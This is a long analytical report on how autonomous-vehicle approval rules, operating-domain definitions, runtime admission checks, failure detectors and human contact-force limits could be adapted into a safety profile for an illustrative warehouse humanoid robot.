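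Auditors next examine the safety management system, separately from the vehicle. This system is the company's procedures for finding hazards, releasing software and learning from incidents over the whole life of the vehicle. A car that passes every test can become dangerous months later because nobody at the company was required to check a software update.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the assurance case, or "safety case" in the UN texts, the draft GTR's "center of gravity". The case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a shuttle bus, one claim might be that it detects pedestrians at night on its route. The evidence would include night tests with dummies, and the argument would be the reasons for thinking that the dummies and test streets are enough like the pedestrians and streets on the route. Together, the claims must show that the system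 is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can repeat a rare and dangerous event thousands of times, but the results are only as good as the software's imitation of tyres, cameras and people. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible, and in places the January draft extended this requirement to the qualifications of the staff who run it. Track tests check the vehicle's real brakes and sensors in staged events, and road tests expose it to events the testers did not anticipate.

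When the system cannot continue, it falls back to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper that lists the usual reasons: a collision, a fault, an order from a remote operator, an exit from the operating domain, or a person who fails to take over when asked. Older texts refer to a "minimal risk" manoeuvre and condition, and a drafting proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaced the older wording in one of the GTR's tables. "Mitigated" seems more accurate because it means only that the risk is reduced, and a car that stops in a motorway lane has rarely reached the lowest risk available. The concept is unfinished, and in September 2026 the British paper still raised open questions about the definition, how to assess the risk, and what the manufacturer must do after the vehicle has stopped.

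Approval also brings duties to record and report. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three tiers in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends. The Alliance objected to the thresholds, arguing that an injury that needs "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing because a minor bump broke a sensor. These are fair complaints about wording, but a regulator who waits for serious injuries will be slow to learn about safety problems.

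European Commission researchers looking for earlier warning signs tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

The approval authority, or a designated assessor in some countries that use the GTR, reviews the case. It can audit the company, ask for demonstrations and run or require further tests. Under Regulation 185, much depends on the skill of the one authority that grants the approval, because the other members recognise its decision. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, the British delegate answered that they apply only to the granting authority, according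 to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A weak assessor in one country could therefore approve a poorly argued case that many other countries would then recognise.

A guidance and interpretation document, dated 13 November 2026, is meant to reduce this risk by getting manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to interpret the rules in the same way. It covers the evidence for each requirement, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment. The May draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also gave guidance on defining the operating domain, on confirmatory tests and on the thresholds for critical occurrences. The draft created no new obligations, so it could help assessors ask better questions but could not set a pass mark where the rules lacked one.

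### The EU's listed uses and numbers

The UN texts let the manufacturer choose the use, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a predefined route with fixed end points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the domain, but the regulation lists conditions that the vehicle must be able to recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and, where relevant, geographical area. At a boundary, the vehicle must perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a "stable and stopped state".

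The regulation also sets numerical requirements for some traffic scenarios. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

The rule for a vehicle that cuts in ahead shows how a regulator can derive such a number. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

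v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the strongest braking, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. The first term comes from basic mechanics. Braking from v at a rate β uses up a gap of v²/(2β), and at speed v the vehicle would cover that gap in v/(2β) seconds. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 s and τ is 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 1.64 seconds.

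For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², presumably because harder braking would throw them to the floor. This raises the threshold to 3.63 seconds, so the rule excuses the bus from avoiding some collisions that the car must avoid. A two-legged robot carrying a full tote may not be able to stop as sharply as an empty-handed one, so a robot profile could borrow this method and use a single formula to set a different walking speed or separation distance for each.

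The regulation requires manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable residual risk. Its best-known number, given in a footnote as an indicative figure, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles each running 16 hours a day would accumulate about 8.8 million hours a year, and we would expect slightly less than one death in that time.

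The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but left the annex containing this figure unchanged. The figure has never been a binding limit, because a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. It would be a poor model for the tote robot, because it counts only deaths and the robot is far more likely to break someone's foot than to kill them. Humanoids also lack accident records comparable to those of buses and trucks, which would be needed to derive such a figure.

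The March amendment mainly concerns valet parking. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year, and the Commission decided to lift this limit for parking first. In return, it added a speed cap of 30 km/h, a duty to avoid all collisions in the direction of travel, and test scenarios for which the approval authority sets pass and fail criteria. In one scenario, testers place a small object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop before reaching it.

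That object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If the manufacturer chose the size of a ten-year-old, passing the test would not show that the system can detect a toddler. An authority can set stricter conditions, and the regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks. Even so, a robot profile should probably not let the manufacturer choose the size of the test object.

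### Argued cases and fixed tests

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group told WP.29 that the group's texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

One reason is that a fixed test presupposes a specific vehicle and place. The UN wanted one text for a motorway pilot, a city taxi and a delivery van, and in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the engineer Siddartha Khastgir describes the result as neutral about both technology and use. A developer can also train a learned system on published scenarios until it passes, without making it much safer outside them. An assurance case can cover situations that no test contains, and the manufacturer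 has to keep it valid as the software changes. Consumer Reports considers this upkeep important because a one-time document would go out of date with the first update.

The Alliance argued the opposite in February 2026, although it supported adopting the GTR. It pointed out that nobody has a measure for a "competent and careful human driver" and that the draft never defines when validation is sufficient, so a manufacturer could test for years without knowing whether it had finished. The Alliance added that rules about a company's procedures set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them. The objection is especially strong in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the law requires standards to be objective.

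Consumer Reports also asked how anyone would measure equivalence to a human driver. It worried that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and called for independent assessment, whereas the Alliance doubted that outside assessors could judge such complex systems and wanted measurable criteria that manufacturers could apply themselves. Both are right that a measure of equivalence is missing. With an assurance case, the difficulty is finding a good assessor rather than designing a good test, and good assessors may be harder to find for robots than for cars.

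A driverless vehicle is even harder to assess when a single learned model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan raised this in October 2026, noting that such a model's decisions are hard to interpret, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts' common view since then is that Regulation 185 generally applies to these systems and that they need no special category. Japan still wants to explore explainability and possible amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group expects at least two rounds of amendments, so changes could be added then.

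The EU's experience with parking suggests that the choice between argument and testing should depend on the size of the domain. A list of tests can cover a good part of a car park, where speeds are low and there are few kinds of road user and a limited number of awkward corners, but it cannot adequately cover a city. The tote robot's marked warehouse zone is more like the car park, so its profile could reasonably require more pass/fail tests than the UN does for cars. The profile would still need an assurance case to justify the list of tests and address whatever it leaves out.

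### What does not carry over to robots

The EU rules treat a stopped vehicle as stable. That is reasonable for a vehicle with four wheels and a handbrake, but a two-legged robot falls over without power.

Road rules also treat contact as failure, but the tote robot has to touch things to do its job. At its illustrative rate of work, it grips a tote 960 times a day, and the time to collision between gripper and tote falls to zero each time. A profile therefore can't prohibit all contact. It has to distinguish a firm grip on a 15 kg tote from the same grip on a worker's hand.

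Type approval works for cars because cars of the same type leave the factory with nearly the same hardware, and few owners later replace parts such as the steering. But warehouse operators may well change a robot's gripper to handle a new kind of tote without changing the software version listed on its certificate.

Driving is also a single task, though a difficult one. The EU's definition covers steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Passengers can change where the car goes but not the kind of work it does. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such limit unless someone builds one in. If a worker tells the tote robot to "clear that aisle", it has to work out whether the order includes the stepladder, the leaking drum and the pallet that a colleague is still unpacking.

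## How should the task and operating domain be bounded?

The task boundary should specify in advance whether an instruction such as "clear that aisle" includes moving a stepladder or a leaking drum. The label "indoor use" is too vague because it doesn't specify the weight of the load, the condition of the floor or who is nearby, all of which determine whether the robot can do the task.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists most of the variables needed to bound a robot's operation: its configuration and tools, payload, object classes, workspace, kinds of contact, distance from people, communications, types of task and supervision. The boundary should also cover lighting, the floor and the wording of instructions. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, vision-language-action models remain highly sensitive to the shape, position and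 appearance of objects, to lighting and to phrasing. They can also react to features of a room that have nothing to do with the task. For example, a learned policy may not treat a tote turned by 30 degrees as the same tote, as a person would.

A profile needs a separate entry for each task, even when the robot stays the same. In *ODE Policy* (2026), a humanoid learned two tasks from 90 demonstrations of each. It picked a toy off the floor and put it in a box in 60% of 20 trials, and put a rice ball in a microwave in 70%. With the model's original action component, the success rates were 35% and 30%. Changing that component seems to have changed which task was harder, although 20 trials are too few to be sure. Neither result is much evidence of how well the robot would handle totes in a warehouse.

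### What ISO 34503 offers

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) groups the operating conditions of automated vehicles into three categories. Scenery covers fixed features such as zones, lanes and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. A definition of the operating domain can include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in certain circumstances. Its limits must be objective, so it would specify "at least 200 lux" (a measure of light falling on a surface) rather than "good lighting".

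The standard also distinguishes the domain a system is designed for, the target domain where it is expected to work, and the current domain, meaning the conditions around it now. A warehouse buyer needs the same distinction because the tote robot's design may exclude wet floors even though the warehouse's loading door lets in rain. ISO accepts that no definition will cover everything in a target domain, so it calls for a fallback when the vehicle leaves its design domain, and for tests inside and outside the boundary.

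Much of this structure carries over to a warehouse. Shelves are scenery, the wireless network is part of the environment, and workers and forklifts are dynamic elements. But ISO 34503 covers only driving, so it has no category for which objects a machine may grip or what people may tell it to do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would add the meaning of the task, physical interaction, tool use and the dynamics of the machine's particular body.

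### Boundaries written by experts

Experts usually write the boundary early in development. This works well for single limits. For example, an engineer can work out a 15 kg payload limit from the strength of the joints, without a dataset.

Combinations of conditions are harder to bound. The tote robot might be able to carry a 15 kg tote and to cross a freshly mopped floor, but not to do both at once. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes such relationships as almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on complex processes like weather. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly argues that complex domains need more than tree-like lists. A tree puts tote weight and floor condition on separate branches, which makes it awkward to exclude only certain pairs.

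### Boundaries derived from data

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, instead build the boundary from records of past operation. Each record is a point with one coordinate per variable, such as load weight or light level. The method has six steps:

1. Label the records as inside the domain or known to be outside it. Set aside some of the inside records for step 6, and merge duplicates among the rest so that a thousand records of the same quiet afternoon count once.
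2. Place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each remaining inside point. For point i, its height at a new condition x is αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)²/sᵢₖ²), where k runs over the variables and sᵢₖ is the bump's width for each one. The height is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. Set the widths from the spacing of the data. Points with close neighbours get bumps wide enough to bridge the usual gaps, and isolated points get narrow ones.
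4. Combine the bumps into one score, α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − αᵢ(x)). If two bumps each have a height of 0.6 at x, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84.
5. Check the points known to be outside. If any scores above a chosen maximum, shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat until none does.
6. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine inside conditions, for example 10%. A new condition is inside if its score reaches the threshold.

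The same records produce the same boundary in any order, so an assessor can reproduce it. The score also falls gradually, so a robot could slow down before reaching the boundary.

The team first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape was known. On a banana-shaped domain, the area shared by the derived and true regions was 0.775 of their combined area. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, scored 0.338. Some established statistical methods ranked conditions slightly better in the two-dimensional tests, so the method's main appeal is its reproducibility.

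The larger test used 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states from two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known domain. At the 10% setting, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the test conditions that were inside, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. In another test, the team removed a dangerous region, where aircraft are close in height and seconds from their nearest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of conditions from that region, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%. The kernel method's rate fell to 0.55% once the team supplied examples from the region as known outside points. This is a good reason for a robot maker to keep records of near misses.

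The method looks less ready for robots than these figures suggest. With five variables and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the conditions outside the true domain, so the calibration in step 6 is essential. A robot's boundary has about ten variables, and some, such as object classes and permitted orders, are not numerical. Christensen and colleagues also acknowledge that their boundary shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If workers often leaned across the tote robot's path during a trial and nobody got hurt, the domain would include that behavior.

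### Boundaries derived from the fallback

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, start from what a vehicle can still do when something fails. In teleoperation, a person drives or guides the vehicle remotely. In their main example, an automated car reaches a construction site that it was not designed for, and a remote operator takes it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can no longer stop the car, and the automated system has to find a safe stop in a place it cannot handle. Braking in a straight line can also be dangerous. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers judged it unsafe on an urban road with another car following.

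One proposal is to allow teleoperation only where the vehicle can reach a minimum-risk condition by itself, without a connection, with a dedicated on-board system suggested for that task. Suppose the automated system can drive a particular highway only in dry weather. A remote operator can also drive it in rain, when the vehicle can still stop itself safely, but no on-board system can handle snow. An authority might then permit the vehicle on that highway in summer but not in winter.

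This removes the need for a perfectly reliable connection, which no vehicle maker can promise because it does not control the mobile network. But the remote operator can no longer help in every place where the automation cannot continue, which is much of the reason for having an operator. The paper is a conceptual argument with a worked example and no experiment. Its dedicated system would also be hard to build, since it must assess its surroundings without human help in places the main system cannot handle.

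The same rule would suit a two-legged robot well. If the tote robot's fallback is to squat and set the tote down, ramps and stairs are outside its domain, however well the policy walks on them. A good profile would probably combine all three approaches, with experts setting the hard limits, data showing which combinations of conditions anyone has tried, and a rule excluding any conditions where the fallback doesn't work.

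### Permission before each task

For a boundary to have any effect, something has to compare it with present conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this runtime admission. The learned model may propose a task, but a separate function decides whether the robot may carry it out. It checks:

- that the task matches an approved capability;
- the robot's identity, configuration and health;
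- the surroundings and any interaction with people;
- permissions and human supervision;
- that monitoring, protection and fallback are available;
- that the evidence behind the approval is still valid for this use.

It then allows the task, restricts it (for example, to a lower speed near a person), denies it (perhaps because a safety sensor has failed) or escalates it to someone who can approve it, as when the task involves a hazardous tool. The checks continue during the task, because a worker may walk into an aisle that was empty when the robot set off.

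Escalating to a supervisor is the response most open to abuse, because a supervisor who gets forty requests a shift will start approving them unread. The profile should therefore list what a supervisor may approve and exclude anything outside the certified boundary.

Brettin and colleagues note that a vehicle with a sharp limit, such as a connection delay of 250 milliseconds, could switch rapidly in and out of its domain when conditions hover around that limit. A profile can prevent this by requiring conditions to improve past the limit by some margin before work resumes.

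### Can a robot recognise unfamiliar conditions?

A boundary gives no protection if the robot cannot recognise it. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that crosses the boundary of its operating domain without detecting it and drives on normally until something fails, by which point it may have no safe way to stop. Ordinary sensors can measure weight or light, but another learned model is usually needed to detect that a scene looks unlike anything in the training data.

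*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested this in simulation with OpenVLA, a widely studied robot model, on ten tabletop tasks. Its detector examined the first camera image and the instruction. It caught 84.6% of the changed conditions and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the normal ones. It caught every change of camera angle, but only 72.5% of lighting changes and 61% of changes in the layout of objects. The weak result on layout is worrying for a warehouse, where people move things all day. At 960 moves a day, a 6.2% false alarm rate would interrupt the tote robot about 60 times, and its workers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

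Even these figures may overstate how well the detector works. It had trained on examples of all seven types of change in the test, so the results do not show how it would handle a new type. It also checked only the start of each task, so it would miss a change halfway through.

Of the 1,400 runs under changed conditions, 751 succeeded, so a robot that refused every unfamiliar scene would miss a good deal of work it could do. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second model that predicts failure from the robot's movements and internal signals as the task proceeds. After 60 actions it scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is useful as a warning but too weak to be the only safeguard, and the robot may already have lifted the tote by the sixtieth action.

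Results on real robots are also mixed. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combined two warning signs on six physical tasks: how far the model's internal features lie from those in its training data, and whether its successive plans agree, since inconsistent plans often precede failure. On a task with cups, the combined detector scored 0.93 out of 1 with one robot model and 0.63 with another. Part of that gap may reflect how often each model failed, which affects this kind of score, but a maker cannot assume that a detector that works with one model will work with another.

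Calibration is another weak point. SAFE, a method from 2025, predicts failure from a policy's internal signals. *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that such detectors warn late or not at all under changed conditions if developers have calibrated them only on familiar ones. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions made the warnings more reliable.

On this evidence, learned detection is useful as an extra layer, but a profile should rely on direct measurement wherever possible. For example, weighing a tote is much safer than using a neural network to judge from its appearance whether it is heavy.

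### A boundary for the tote robot

The table below gives a possible boundary for the invented warehouse robot. All its figures are illustrative.

| Variable | Inside the boundary | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving totes from shelves to the conveyor, up to 60 an hour for 16 hours a day | Task log |
| Body and tools | The certified robot, gripper and software version | Identity check at start-up |
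| Payload | Up to 15 kg, including the tote | Stock record before the lift, wrist force sensors during it |
| Object classes | Approved totes, intact and dry | Barcode and camera |
| Workspace | Marked zone, listed shelves and conveyor | Map and position tracking |
| Contact modes | Gripping totes and setting them down; no intended contact with people | Force sensors |
| Human proximity | Trained workers only, with the robot slowing when one is near | Badge gate and separate laser scanner |
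| Lighting and floor | At least 200 lux; floor dry, level and clear | Light sensor, inspection every shift, workers' reports |
| Network | Connected at the start of each move; able to stop safely without a connection | Connection test, regular fallback tests |
| Permitted instructions | Tote moves ordered through the warehouse system or a trained worker's terminal; "stop" from anyone | Login and a fixed order form |
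| Supervision | A trained supervisor on shift and able to reach the zone | Supervisor's login |

Rain may blow in through the loading door an hour after the inspection and wet an aisle. If a worker reports it, admission can deny moves through that aisle and allow the others. If nobody does, the robot may not detect the water until it slips while carrying a full tote, and its safety then depends on its fallback. A boundary drawn from data might include wet floors if the robot had crossed a few damp patches without falling. The floor check is the weakest entry in the table, and a moisture sensor by the door would probably help more than a better vision model.

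Suppose a robot is approved only for loads up to 15 kg, and the stock record lists a tote at 14 kg, but someone has added a few items. When the robot begins to lift the tote, its wrist sensors measure 17 kg, so it lowers the tote and leaves it for a worker. The robot may well be strong enough to lift it, but the load exceeds the approved limit, so the supervisor should have no button that overrides the refusal. The robot should also allow for sensor error. If the sensors can be wrong by 0.5 kg, it should refuse any load measured above 14.5 kg.

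If a visitor wanders into the zone, points at a tote and says "bring that over here", a policy trained to follow spoken instructions might obey, because nothing in the sentence shows whether the visitor is entitled to give orders. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends least privilege, under which each person and system gets only the permissions its role requires. In this zone, the only spoken order the robot accepts is "stop", so it can refuse the request without working out who the visitor is. The visitor's presence is the more urgent problem, since only trained workers may enter. The robot should stop approaching and alert the supervisor. Accepting "stop" from anyone will cause some delays when people misuse it, but that seems acceptable.

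### Do narrow boundaries defeat the purpose?

People buy a general-purpose robot partly because they cannot list in advance everything they will want it to do. A table like this one could seem to reduce an expensive humanoid to a single-purpose machine. If every new kind of tote needs fresh approval, a simpler machine might do the job for less.

One reply is that risks are intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues this about general-purpose models, because they have too many possible uses. The argument mainly concerns models such as GPT-3, but it applies at least as well to robots, since each new use can bring different loads, surfaces and bystanders.

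One robot could also hold separate narrow approvals for moving totes, sweeping aisles and unloading pallets, and admission would apply whichever one fits the task. Brettin and colleagues describe a similar proposal from driving researchers, which splits a car's domain into "micro" domains, with slower and more careful driving on ice, for example. Owners could add approvals as evidence accumulates, under the rules for reassessment.

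The objection still applies to the burden of testing. If each added task takes months to test, a general-purpose robot loses much of its advantage, and its maker will be tempted to write boundaries so broad that they restrict little. For now, new tasks often need their own training, so approval adds to work that developers are already doing. *ODE Policy*, for example, used 90 demonstrations per task. If robots can reliably learn a new job from a single sentence, approval will become the slowest step.

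## Which capability and safety thresholds should be set?

A boundary limits where the tote robot may work, but the profile also needs numbers for how well the robot must work there and how much harm it is allowed to do.

### Four outcomes of a trial

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts trials into four outcomes:

- Safe success: the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation.
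- Safe failure: the robot does not complete the task, but it keeps people safe and someone can still put things right.
- Unsafe success: the robot completes the task by breaking a safety limit, a procedure or a limit on its authority.
- Unsafe failure: the robot fails and also causes harm or unacceptable risk.

The main measure is then

safe-success rate = (safe successes) / (all trials evaluated)

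The table below gives invented results for three tote robots, each asked to make 1,000 moves.

| Robot | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Completed | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 940 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 95% | 1.5% |
| B | 800 | 150 | 20 | 30 | 95% | 18% |
| C | 296 | 4 | 699 | 1 | 30% | 0.5% |

Robot B is twelve times as likely as A to do something unsafe, but a buyer who compared only completed moves would rate them equally. Robot C appears safest only because it refused 695 of its moves. Of the 305 it attempted, five (1.6%) had unsafe outcomes, a slightly worse rate than A's. A profile should therefore count unsafe outcomes per attempted move as well as per trial. The survey also recommends splitting safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions, since otherwise a robot that stops for a child would get the same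 mark as one that stops for a shadow.

Real policies differ in the same way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. These covered such things as contact force, the tilt of a carried object and whether the robot pushed other objects aside. Two tabletop policies, π0.5 and InternVLA-M1, succeeded in 96.6% and 96.4% of runs, but only 77.6% and 81.5% of their runs were free of violations. Each of the fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one limit in 18–28% of runs. On kitchen tasks, the policy with the highest success rate, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine on safety. Some of these violations are mild, because moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm counts as one.

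*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four policies on 97 simulated tasks in which the obvious way to finish was unsafe. In one, the robot had to move a coffee can that was holding up a bottle. About 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. That figure would probably be much lower in ordinary work, where fewer tasks contain such hazards, though warehouse totes do lean on one another. The policies' safe-success rate fell from 9.8% to 5.9% when they were warned about the specific hazard. The policy least likely to leave an unsafe scene behind completed only about 11% of its tasks, so its good record may come partly from rarely getting far enough to cause that kind of hazard.

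However, a robot can learn to refuse hazardous tasks and still complete safe ones. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a real robot arm on five families of task, each with safe instructions and a similar hazardous one. After ordinary training, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the training also included examples of refusal, it completed 47.4% and 0.4%. A robot that is bad at everything would also complete few hazardous tasks, so a profile should require both completion rates from the same set of trials.

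### How hard may a robot touch someone?

For contact with people, a profile can borrow the force and pressure limits that ISO/TS 15066, now part of ISO 10218-2, sets for each part of the body. The limits are lower when a body part is clamped than when it is struck and can move back. The table compares the limits in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) with newer ones proposed in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). The DGUV guide comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers and has the same values as ISO/TS 15066.

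| Body region | Clamping pressure, DGUV | Clamping force, DGUV | Impact force, DGUV | Clamping force, Behrens | Impact force, Behrens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N | 120–160 N | 250–390 N |
| Chest | 120–170 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N | 60–80 N | 110 N |
| Face | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | No extra allowance | 40 N | 70 N |

The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 100 people until the pressure began to hurt. The limit is the third quartile of those pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of the people tested began to feel pain at or below it. For the force limits, researchers reviewed 180 published sources and chose values below the lowest grade of injury on a standard medical scale. They doubled these values for free impacts, except on the head.

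Behrens and colleagues call most of the limits preliminary because nobody had checked the literature values by experiment. They tested 112 adults with a slow press and a swinging pendulum. Their results for hands are close to the existing limits, but for the chest they propose a limit less than half the impact force now permitted. They also repeated the earlier pressure test on eleven people with an identical metal block. At the 90th percentile, the pain threshold for the abdomen was 49 N/cm², compared with 335 N/cm² in the original study.

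But the existing limits may also be too strict. Behrens and colleagues themselves ask whether the onset of pain is the right criterion, since it will make robots slow, and early studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, people began to feel pain below the ISO limits and reached the most they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. For trained adults whom robots rarely touch, the present limits seem to protect reasonably well against injury, though not against pain. They would be a poor guide for homes because these studies tested no children.

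A single force limit for each body part may also be too simple. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), Han, Park and colleagues struck the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men with a wedge and a cylinder, and the sharper shape typically hurt at a lower force. A profile for the tote robot should therefore specify which edge or corner of the tote the assessor tests. It should also specify the measuring device, because the same collision produces different readings on a stiff spring and a soft one. The *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) from IFA, the accident insurers' research institute, converts the limits for each device. In its example, the limit is 250 N for the back of the hand on one device and 150 N for the arm on a softer one.

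These limits are hard to meet with a heavy load. Behrens and colleagues use a simplified model in which the peak force is roughly v√(mc), where v is the speed of impact, m the moving mass and c the stiffness of the body part. DGUV uses a stiffness of 25 N/mm for the chest. At that stiffness, a 15 kg tote moving at 0.5 metres per second, the speed limit near people in China's new humanoid standards, would hit the chest with a peak force of about 306 N, which is above the 280 N limit. To stay within the proposed 110 N, the robot would have to slow to 0.18 metres per second, and a ten-metre walk would take almost all of the minute it has for each move. The estimate leaves out the robot's own mass, which would raise the force, and the worker's freedom to move back, which would lower it.

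DGUV reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It considers force limits alone unsuitable as protection when workpieces are large, angular and heavy. The tote robot should stay away from workers when it is loaded. Contact limits should be a backup, though they wouldn't help much if the robot fell on someone.

### How reliable must a safety function be?

The scanner that stops the robot near a worker can fail. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions such as this stop from performance level a, the lowest, to e. For robots that rely on force limits, DGUV requires level d and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. Level d means at least 10⁻⁷ but fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which are failures that could leave the function unable to protect anyone.

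The tote robot runs for 5,840 hours a year, so at the weakest permitted rate its scanner system would fail dangerously about once in 171 years. A fleet of 100 such robots would have one such failure roughly every 20 months. A failure injures someone only if a worker is in the robot's way before the robot or its operator detects the fault.

Engineers can calculate these rates for relays, sensors and circuits because these parts wear out or break at random, and manufacturers have records of how often. Khlaaf points out that software failures, by contrast, are systematic, meaning that they result from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. ISO 13849-1 therefore gives conventional software no failure rate and instead prescribes how engineers must specify, write, review and test it. This works reasonably well when someone can write down what the code should do, such as "cut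 the speed if the scanner reports an object within two metres", and check each line against that description.

An assessor cannot check a neural network that recognises people against a specification, because there is no complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera and the network has no readable code to check. If the network misses people who kneel behind totes, its failure rate depends on how often workers kneel there. That varies between warehouses, so the maker can't give a single rate on a data sheet. Duplicating the network doesn't help much, because two copies that see the same image will miss the same worker. If workers approached the tote robot ten times an hour and the network was their only protection, it could miss no more than one approach in ten million to stay within the highest failure rate allowed for level d.

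ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on AI and functional safety, offers a way to sort such cases. It asks how closely the AI is involved in safety:

- At usage level A, the AI runs inside the safety-related system. In A1 it can make decisions automatically, and in A2 it cannot, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- At level B, engineers use AI only while developing the system.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
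- At level D, the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, to show that the system has the necessary properties. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

In the tote robot, a network that detects workers and triggers a stop would be at level A1. The policy that grasps totes would probably be at level C, because a clumsy policy makes the scanner intervene more often. Like the EU machinery rules, the classification encourages makers to keep learned models out of the safety function. But the report is guidance and sets no failure rate for a neural network. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements, with separate parts for advice on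 applying them and worked examples. A profile would still need to state how often the network may miss someone in its domain.

### How often may harm occur?

A profile needs a maximum rate of harm for the whole robot, per hour or per task, that covers every cause. A reliable scanner, for example, does not prevent the tote robot from leaving a tote half off the conveyor. EU rules for driverless vehicles include an indicative number of deaths per hour, but a rate per move suits the tote robot better because most of its hazards come from handling totes.

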